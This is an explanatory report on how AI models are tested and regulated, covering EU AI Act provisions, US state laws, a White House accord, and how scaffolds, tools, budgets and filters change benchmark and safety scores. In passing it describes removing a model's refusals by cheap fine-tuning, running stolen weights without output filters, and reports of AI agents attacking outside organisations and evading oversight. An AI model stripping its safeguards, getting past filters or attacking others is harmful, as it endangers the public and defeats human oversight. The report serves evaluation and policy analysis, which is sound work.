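Testers must also match the model's expected use, including equivalent scaffolds or tools. This covers integrations under consideration for the model, and known integrations of similar models if the developer cannot rule out similar use. The requirement partly covers the start-up's coding assistant. If the model's developer knows that such assistants exist, it should test with a comparable scaffold, though not necessarily the start-up's own. Testers could still leave out a new kind of scaffold.

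The two requirements can lead to quite different configurations. To imitate the criminal group, a tester might use (w′, h₁, t₁, ∅, b₁), where further training has removed the refusals from w′ and no outside filters remain. To represent ordinary use, the tester needs something close to the product, (w, h, t, g, b). The tester can infer little about accidents in the product from a result for the attacker's configuration, and a good result for the product is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could achieve.

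Under Appendix 3.3, if a developer's decision to release a model relies on a safeguard, evaluators have to test whether the safeguard works, including against jailbreaks and attempts to remove it by fine-tuning. For these tests, they therefore put back the safeguards they left out when measuring the model's capability.

Ordinary customers can't switch safeguards off, so evaluators need special access. Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, this includes, where appropriate, the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, which has had little or no training to refuse. At least 20 business days is considered suitable for most evaluations, and evaluators should have enough engineering support to find bugs or refusals that lower the scores. Independent outside evaluators should also get adequate access and resources.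 After release, the developer must give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

The access rule only requires developers to provide a helpful-only version "if it exists", so a developer that never made one can supply a version that still refuses some requests. An outside team that can only send prompts cannot remove those refusals by fine-tuning, as the developer's own testers could, so its scores may be too low.

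### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A developer doesn't need independent evaluators for a particular risk, either before or after release, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about the model and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. An older model can therefore qualify without having gone through the Code's assessment.

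The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant state-of-the-art but light-weight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tool access, safeguards or anything else that would materially raise the risk.

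Whether a model meets the benchmark condition depends heavily on the test configuration. Suppose the reference model solves 42% of a set of hacking tasks without tools and the new model solves 40%, so the new model passes. With a terminal and more computing power, the reference model solves 50% and the new one 70%. The other conditions would rule out the exemption if the developer knew this, but a developer that had run only the first comparison might not know.

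To limit this problem, the Code requires a wide safety margin for uncertainty, and the benchmarks must follow its general rules for evaluations. But the Code does not specify which version of each model to compare. Comparing only the versions on sale could be misleading, because stronger refusals can hide the fact that one model is more capable than another.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

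Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the main training run and includes everything its developer does to it afterward. However many times the developer fine-tunes it, before or after release, it remains one model that the developer must keep assessing. The guidelines treat changes by other companies differently.

An outside company becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This is difficult to judge case by case, so the guidelines use compute as an indicator. If C₀ is the compute that trained the original model and C₁ is the compute used for the modification, the company is likely to become the provider when:

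C₁ > C₀ / 3

In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said the threshold is high because many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and the Commission does not want a small modification to trigger all of a developer's duties.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens needs about:

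C₀ = 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares three possible modifications, assuming each trains all the weights in one pass through its data.

| Modification | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to stop refusing | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00007% | No |
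| Training on a company's documents | 10 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.07% | No |
| Long additional training for a new language | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 40% | Yes |

The number of weights appears in both C₀ and C₁ and cancels out. In this simple case, a modifier crosses the threshold only by training on more than a third as much text as the original developer used. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently cross it, and says that its approach may change.

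Modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute (C₀) use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. For a very large model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a modifier who knows C₀ has a threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while one who doesn't has a threshold a tenth as high.

The answer can also depend on what counts as compute. For models with systemic risk, developers have to include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even data they discarded. They do not have to include the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation). Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%.

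The first row of the table is the hardest case for the rule. Ten million tokens could be 10,000 example conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and researchers have removed refusals with far less data. The modified model might answer questions about weapons that the original always declined. That would be a large change in behaviour, but the compute used to modify the model is only about 1/500,000 of the threshold.

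The guidelines leave some room to treat this modifier as a provider anyway, because compute is only an indicator of whether the change significantly affects the model's capabilities or systemic risk. But they explicitly allow exceptions to the compute test for whether a model is general-purpose, and they mention none to the test for modifiers. The guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

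The main argument for the threshold is that the original developer should already have accounted for small modifications. The Commission reasons that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk, which implies that it can foresee the effect of smaller ones. Under the Code, the developer also tests versions with few or no safeguards. If a fine-tune only removes refusals, those tests should already have measured the capability it exposes.

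That argument is weaker when a fine-tune adds something new. A company might train a model on a small private collection of laboratory protocols, or accidentally teach it to deceive users. The original developer did not have that data and could not have tested the fine-tuned model. The compute threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies paperwork, but a poor way to judge whether an old test result still holds.

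Changes to other parts of a configuration do not count toward the threshold. A company that adds a better scaffold, more tools or a larger computing budget uses no training compute, so C₁ is zero however much the system's abilities improve.

### European deadlines and enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. Fines became possible on 2 August 2026, according to a European Commission Q&A updated in July 2026. The July 2026 amendments pushed the deadlines for high-risk systems back to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide from an independent website about the Act, puts the delay at 16 months for listed sensitive uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products.

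| Object | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | Already apply, with fines since 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models released earlier | By 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the Commission can fine a developer for failing to evaluate a powerful model. But the bank's loan-scoring system does not yet need a conformity assessment, so the rule on substantial modification has little practical effect for now.

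The July amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group made both. The Office can then examine the model and the product together. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that national authorities oversee most other systems. For the start-up's coding assistant, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the product.

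The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers in August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set of requests asked about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

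In October, a dispute arose over whether the Act applies to models that developers are still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which their AI agents had attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Some legal experts argued that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market.

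Under that answer, a developer comes under the rules only if it fails to contain its model during the test, and then only after the incident. The Act does impose some earlier duties, since a developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends if it expects to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. But if the official's view is right, a powerful unreleased model can run for months before the rules on evaluation apply.

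### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

Fine-tuning a frontier model does not by itself make someone a regulated developer, because the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. A company that removes a model's refusals with 10,000 examples uses far less, and also falls short of the European threshold.

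A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law sets no size threshold for a substantial modification, but these large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide what counts as one.

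The developer decides what is assessed, much as a vendor does in a Common Criteria security target. Readers can check whether the company follows its own criteria, but the law sets no minimum of the kind a protection profile provides. One company might treat every major fine-tune as a substantial change while another counts only new training runs, so their reports may cover different versions.

California's law addresses models used only inside a company more clearly than the EU official's answer does. It requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

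New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version covered models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million, which would have included some smaller models for which the EU does not count the parent model's compute. Developers' testing procedures had to consider whether someone could make a model more dangerous by modifying it, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software.

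The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought much of it into line with California's law, including on reports about substantially modified versions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The changes make compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states, but the June 2025 text was more explicit about testing a model with changed weights, added software and a larger budget.

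### What the White House accord will audit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

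The accord requires each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that its controls work. It also requires an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

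The audit therefore assesses the company's controls. The quoted terms do not name any version of a model or specify whether the auditor should test without safeguards, with customers' tools or after fine-tuning. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord also does not establish a single testing method or a common government-appointed auditor, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

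The words "as intended" also make the company's own design the standard. Suppose a company builds a filter for its public chatbot but leaves it out of the service it sells to programmers. An auditor could confirm that the filter runs as designed, which NIST calls verification, without validating the product, because the check would reveal nothing about the unfiltered service.

A broad audit could still be valuable. Because the monitoring starts during training, an auditor could check whether the company ran its planned tests on unreleased models and acted on the results. This would cover the testing phase that European officials say is normally outside their rules. The accord does not settle whether auditors will do this, so it depends on the contract between the company and its auditor.

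CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the deadlines the White House announced on 3 December 2026. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. "Model safety" sounds broader than the accord's own wording, but the announcement does not define it either.

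## Leaving out scaffolds, tools and computing budgets

European rules leave developers a good deal of choice about which configuration to test, and the White House accord doesn't specify one. That choice can change a score more than a new model version does. In September 2026, one model scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. On some coding tests, a different scaffold made almost no difference to the number of tasks solved, although it could make each task far more expensive.

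### How a scaffold changes a result

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to send it whatever information it needs at each step. In a long task, the scaffold therefore determines how much of the model's earlier work is included in its input.

Many models write out private reasoning before they act. The scaffold can keep this reasoning in the conversation or delete it after each step. Suppose a coding assistant works out that a login bug comes from a shared library, then opens the library. If the scaffold keeps only the actions, the model can see on the next call that it opened the library, but not why. It then has to repeat the diagnosis or guess.

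Long histories cause another problem, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When the window fills up, some scaffolds drop the oldest messages (truncation), which loses early discoveries entirely. Others replace the history with a summary (compaction), which keeps the main points but may lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model that produced the two scores above, describes a third method for the company's coding product, Codex. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next and can search earlier windows for anything missing from the notes. The feature was experimental at launch, but OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. Two tests of Codex a month apart could therefore use the same weights but different scaffolds.

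Scaffolds also differ in when they retry and when they stop. After a failed repair, one scaffold might return the error message and let the model try again, while another submits the first answer. A strict step limit can end a run that was about to succeed, while a loose one lets a stuck agent keep spending money, though it occasionally recovers.

### The ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments, while the best frontier model tested at launch scored 0.37%.

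The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI took to complete it, then:

level score = min(1, (h / a)²)

The baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that needs twice as many actions scores 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. An AI that beats the baseline gets no bonus. Later levels also count for more. A score of 60% therefore does not mean the AI solved 60% of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

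The dispute about scaffolds began when an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to two features of the official scaffold.

First, the scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the scaffold dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. If each view of the game took 4,000 characters, the history would hold about 43 views, but some games last hundreds of moves.

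OpenAI ran Sol again with its reasoning retained and with compaction instead of truncation, as in the company's own products. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. It thought less before each move because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch. These percentages are not directly comparable with the official 7.8%, which comes from a separate "semi-private" set of games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

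### GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The "Standard harness" gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The "Provider Adapter harness" uses the memory features that the model's vendor designed, which for Astra preserve the hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost of each run at six reasoning settings.

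| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

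Each headline score is the best result with its scaffold, and the two scores come from different reasoning settings. At any single setting, the adapter added 36 to 81 points.

With the standard scaffold, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting, but with the adapter the setting made almost no difference. The effects of the scaffold and the reasoning budget are therefore not additive. A plausible explanation is that the model keeps losing its earlier reasoning with the standard scaffold, so its score depends on how much it can work out afresh at each move, while the adapter lets it build on what it already knows.

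Retained reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, though. With reasoning set to "none", the model should have little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction, or some other difference between the scaffolds, probably caused most of that increase. ARC Prize's results don't separate the effects of retained reasoning and compaction.

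Another odd result is that Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning on the standard scaffold. Chance may partly explain this, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

Surprisingly, each step up in reasoning made the run cheaper with the adapter, and the maximum setting was the cheapest with the standard scaffold. More reasoning costs more per move, but a player that understands the game probably needs fewer moves, each of which is a paid request. At the same reasoning setting, the adapter cut the cost by between 34% and 60%. ARC Prize also looked at the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both scaffolds, including the public games, and found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

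### The comparison with 7.8%

OpenAI's launch announcement put Astra's 99.9%, scored with the adapter, in the same row as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, scored with the standard scaffold. In a footnote, OpenAI said it had run Astra with a harness that "changes two settings", but it did not say that Sol's score came from a different harness.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. The valid comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, since both scores come from the standard scaffold. Using the notation for configurations, with h₁ for the standard scaffold and h₂ for the adapter, the apparent improvement has two parts:

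S(Astra, h₂) − S(Sol, h₁) = [S(Astra, h₁) − S(Sol, h₁)] + [S(Astra, h₂) − S(Astra, h₁)]

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7)

92.1 = 54.9 + 37.2

About 55 points of the increase therefore came from changing the model and 37 from changing the scaffold. This split depends on which change is made first. Calculating it with the adapter first would require Sol's adapter score on the same games, but the closest available figure is 38.3%, from the public set.

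OpenAI had explained in July that benchmark scores also measure "less visible choices" about settings and harness design, so it knew enough to note the difference in the table itself. But TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. Similar memory features took Sol to only 38.3% on the public games, so Astra's score of nearly 100% also depended on its weights.

Even with the adapter, Astra has more than one published score. TNW reports that a pre-launch draft sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum reasoning. The final announcement used 99.9%, from the run at high reasoning. OpenAI says its tables show the best score at any reasoning setting. This tends to make a score slightly too high when each setting is run only once.

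### The ranking changes in November

The same pattern appeared in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes ARC Prize's results for two versions of GPT-6.2 in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and gives those for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
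| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% | 18.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% | 43.3 |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first of the three models with the standard scaffold and last with the adapter. The standard-scaffold ranking deserves more weight because those scores differ by up to 24 points. With the adapter, all three models score within 2.3 points of each other and close to the maximum, so a single run can't establish a reliable order.

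When scores are near the maximum, cost can still distinguish systems that score almost the same. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score with the adapter cost about $4,100, while GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% two months earlier cost almost $19,000. GPT-6.2 Sol cost about $1,500. With the standard scaffold, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% at a cost of $24,200.

Summaries can still omit the labels. ARC Prize reports the two conditions separately, but the summary table in its *Results* has only one ARC-AGI-3 figure for each release. For GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, the table lists the adapter scores, 100.00% and 97.72%. A reader who looks only at that table would not learn that Claude leads GPT-6.2 with the standard scaffold.

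### Why the effect is smaller on other tests

Scaffolds made less difference in some coding tests. The research group Epoch AI compared scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models try to fix real software problems, and found differences of up to 11 points for one model and 15 for another. In a July 2026 comparison of coding agents, the scaffold changed the pass rate by 0 to 8 points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

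Part of the explanation is probably that the model can recover more of what the scaffold deletes when it is coding than when it is playing a puzzle game. A coding agent can reopen a file, rerun the tests and see which lines it has already changed, so the repository serves as a kind of memory. In a puzzle game, the model can see the current screen but not what happened 50 moves ago. If it learned a rule then and the scaffold has deleted both the observation and the reasoning, it has to use more moves to rediscover the rule.

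The scoring rule then magnifies the loss. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 moves, and a model takes 10 with a good scaffold and 20 with a poor one. The model would succeed both times on a pass-or-fail test, but on ARC-AGI-3 it would score 100% and 25%. Later levels also count for more, and by then the model has the longest history to remember. In an ordinary coding benchmark, the same inefficiency would only raise the cost. This fits the July coding comparison, where the cost varied far more than the pass rate.

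The effect also depends on the model. Remembering the games helps little if a model can't understand them or already scores close to 100%. It probably helps most when a model can solve the problem but loses track of its progress. A tester therefore can't assume that the 37 points from Astra apply to another model, or to Astra on another benchmark.

Finally, some scaffolds contain part of the solution. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built scaffold, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The scaffold's builders had contributed strategies that worked for one game and didn't transfer. By contrast, a scaffold that preserves the model's own reasoning contains no information about any particular game.

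General-purpose scaffolds can still have very large effects. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Outside teams normally have only the public games, so the two scores probably come from different games, and it is uncertain how much of the gap is due to the scaffold. But Strands also reports that the model completed every level, which would be hard to explain by easier games alone, and ARC Prize considers the public games harder than the semi-private ones.

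### Tests without tools

Leaving out tools is different from using a weaker scaffold. A scaffold affects how well the model uses the abilities it already has, while a tool such as a code interpreter gives it a new way to act. Tools and scaffolds often change together, because adding a tool requires a scaffold that can run it.

ARC Prize turns off additional tools by default and declares any exception in the published configuration files. Web search is a particular concern because it could leak the unpublished puzzles. The buttons that a player presses in ARC-AGI-3 are part of the game, and human players have the same ones, so they do not count as additional tools. In the notation, the buttons are part of the tasks T, while a code interpreter would be part of the tools t.

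ARC Prize also ran Astra in a separate scaffold called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run programs. Astra built its own software for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict how patrols would move, and check its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It doesn't compare them with its human tests, because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

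Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.2, which thezvi summarises, provide the most useful recent figures on the size of the effect. They give the model's scores with and without tools on Chartography and BenchCAD 2.1, a computer-aided design benchmark, and include an earlier Claude model for comparison.

| Benchmark and model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
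|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography, Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 89% | 25 | 69% |
| Chartography, Claude Fable 5.2 | 73% | 92% | 19 | 70% |
| BenchCAD 2.1, best earlier Claude | 49% | 65% | 16 | 31% |
| BenchCAD 2.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | 75% | 83% | 8 | 32% |

The tools removed nearly the same share of errors for the older and newer models, about 70% on Chartography and a little under a third on BenchCAD. This share is the gain from the tools divided by the percentage the model got wrong without them. In points, the gain on BenchCAD was half as large for the newer model, so the tools seem less valuable to it by that measure.

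Estimating from the share of errors removed gives a tester a better rough estimate than adding a fixed number of points. Adding Opus 5.5's 25-point gain to Fable 5.2's 73% predicts 98% on Chartography, while removing 69% of Fable's errors predicts about 92%, which is what Anthropic measured. But two benchmarks are too few to establish a general rule.

Part of the gain from adding tools may also come from a larger computing budget. A model that can run code usually takes more steps, reads the output and corrects itself, so it may use more computing power than the version without tools. To isolate the effect of the tools, a tester would need to give both versions the same limits on text, time and cost. Even then, the limits could be too tight for one of them.

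On BenchCAD, Fable 5.2 without tools scored 10 points higher than the earlier model with tools. A company that tested the new model only without tools could see that it was better than the old product, but would still underestimate the new product's score by 8 points.

### Computing budgets

Testers have to limit the computing budget, and the score may depend on that limit even if the weights, scaffold and tools stay the same.

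The number of attempts is the easiest part of the budget to analyse. OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench, where a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for Sol.

If every task were equally difficult and the attempts were independent, a model with success rate p would solve a share of 1 − (1 − p)⁴ within four attempts. For Sol, this formula predicts:

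1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴ = 1 − 0.441⁴ ≈ 0.962

The prediction was 96.2%, but the measured result was 68.7%. Sol evidently solved some tasks quite reliably and failed others every time, so the tester has to run the extra attempts rather than estimate their effect from the average success rate. The gain from extra attempts can also be useless to a customer who cannot tell which of the four answers is correct.

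More reasoning can change a ranking too. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.2 led the other models with 65 at its maximum setting. Thezvi notes that at the next setting down, the leading models were tied at 62, so the index gives a buyer who would not pay for the maximum setting no reason to prefer Claude. Thezvi also attributes Fable 5.2's improvement on AutomationBench, from 42.5% to 51.4%, essentially to higher spending.

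Sometimes testers use a setting that customers can't. TNW reports that OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a test of attacking software from 5.5% to 11.5% after the Astra launch. The higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't select, and OpenAI said it was investigating whether to restore the lower score. The lower score is closer to what a customer could obtain, though the higher one is still relevant to what the weights can do.

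Very large computing budgets can produce results that a smaller test would miss. In a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, models solved some tasks only at very large budgets. Anthropic tested how far teams of Claude Fable 5.2 agents could get in translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The largest team in the test scored 35%. A team of 1,000 agents then completed the whole proof in 30 hours, which is 30,000 agent-hours if all of them worked throughout.

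Such budgets are too large for most routine testing. ARC Prize's policy limits each run on its semi-private games to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more, and the most expensive cost almost $50,000. Enforcing the limit strictly would have stopped them all before they finished. The adapter runs would probably have progressed further by then because they cost less, so the same dollar limit could have widened the gap between the scaffolds.

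Time limits raise a similar problem when the scaffold changes along with the model. OpenAI says that Astra in an updated version of Codex completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing product with Sol. That helps a customer who is getting both updates, but it doesn't show how much faster Astra would be in the old scaffold. On OSWorld 2.0, a separate test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra at about 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for Sol at about 75 minutes. Because the times are published with the scores, readers can see that Astra's higher score didn't come from working longer.

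### A common scaffold or the vendor's own

ARC Prize originally wanted its official scores to reflect the model and as little else as possible. It argues that a system with truly general intelligence should cope with an unfamiliar game through a simple interface, as people do, without help designed for the task. Using the same interface for everyone also makes scores easier to compare. If one company supplied a much better scaffold than another, the difference in scores might reflect the work of the first company's engineers.

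OpenAI replies that the common scaffold was a poor match for its models because it removed their reasoning during long tasks. OpenAI trains the models to keep that reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex normally keep it too.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the argument was also partly about whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, the standard scores gave Claude an advantage unrelated to its weights.

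The same article compares OpenAI's new score of 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. That comparison came from correcting an earlier unfair one, but it is also unfair because OpenAI's score comes from the public games and Claude's is an official score.

In response, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet ruled out scaffolds that were built for ARC-AGI-3 or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted settings that were available to all of a company's customers and had not been developed for the test. He said that using different settings for different companies could create a "parity issue", but he considered this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and costs.

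The Duke experiment shows why that sensible distinction matters. We learn about the author from a hand-built strategy for one game, while a general memory feature can help with games that nobody has seen. The boundary won't always be so clear, because a company could develop a general feature after studying its failures on a benchmark and then offer it to every customer. The feature might be useful to them, or it might mainly help with tasks that resemble the test.

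The vendor's own scaffold is limited evidence of what users get. OpenAI recommends that developers use its newer Responses API, which makes it easy to retain reasoning, instead of its older Chat Completions API. A customer who hasn't switched may get performance closer to the standard result. OpenAI also warns that its tests may give slightly different results from ChatGPT because the instructions and tools can differ. The adapter is closer to the product than the standard scaffold is, but it is still a different system from the product.

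The adapter also leaves outside testers with less evidence about how the model reached its moves and score. With the standard scaffold, they can read the notes that the model carries forward, but ARC Prize can't see the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves for Astra. It can still verify the moves and the score.

OpenAI has itself used a generic scaffold "for a fair comparison" when measuring how often its own and other companies' models caused unintended harm in computer-use tasks. It left out protections that its products normally include. This is consistent with its position on ARC-AGI-3 only if the scaffold suited every model reasonably well, and using the same scaffold for all of them doesn't establish that.

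ARC Prize now plans to report both results, which is better than choosing one. If a company claims that its new weights are better than its old ones, it should compare them in the same scaffold, and preferably in more than one. For a customer choosing a product, the vendor's own scaffold and the cost are more relevant. The standard scores already show a large improvement in the model between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra ranks higher depends on the scaffold, and their adapter scores are too close to show which is better.

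## Leaving out filters, routing and system prompts

Vendors add scaffolds and tools mainly to let a system do more, and add system prompts, filters and routers to control what it does. Safety testers often leave out these controls because they reach the model through the API instead of the public app. A safety score for the model may therefore overstate or understate the product's safety.

### What happens to a request

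When someone asks a chemistry question in a chatbot app, the app puts a system prompt in front of it. This is a block of instructions and facts written by the vendor, and the model receives it and the question as one text. The instructions might limit the topics the model discusses, and the facts can fill gaps in its training. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces one such fact, a notice to Claude that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models in June 2026. Claude's training data ends before the suspension, so a tester who asked about it without the notice might get a false denial that no app user would see.

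An input filter may check the question before it reaches the model. The filter is often a classifier, a separate AI model that recognises certain kinds of request. If it flags the question, the software can refuse to answer, or a router can send the question to a different model. An output filter may check the finished answer, and the app can add something beside it, such as a link to an official website.

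If a tester removes the filters, the product may look less safe than it is, because harmful answers that customers would never receive count against it. But the same test can reveal a risk that testing with the filters would miss. If a model readily explains how to make a poison and only the output filter blocks the explanation, someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter and get the explanation.

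Leaving out the filters can also make the product look better than it is. A filter that wrongly blocks a pharmacist's question about poisons makes the product less useful, and a test of the model alone won't detect those errors.

A tester has to run the model and the filter together to find out how many harmful answers the full system gives. Multiplying their separate failure rates assumes that the failures are independent, but a request that the model wrongly answers may also be more likely to get past the filter. Suppose the model answers 100 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the filter misses 50 of the same 1,000. If the failures were independent, the filter would miss 5% of the 100 requests that the model answers, and the system would give 5 harmful answers. If 40 of the filter's 50 misses are requests that the model answers, the system gives 40.

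### Safety scores with three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much safety scores changed when different software passed the same questions to the same six models. The models were the February 2026 versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

The 2,617 questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. The third, a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. The fourth measures sycophancy, which here means agreeing with an opinion because the user holds it.

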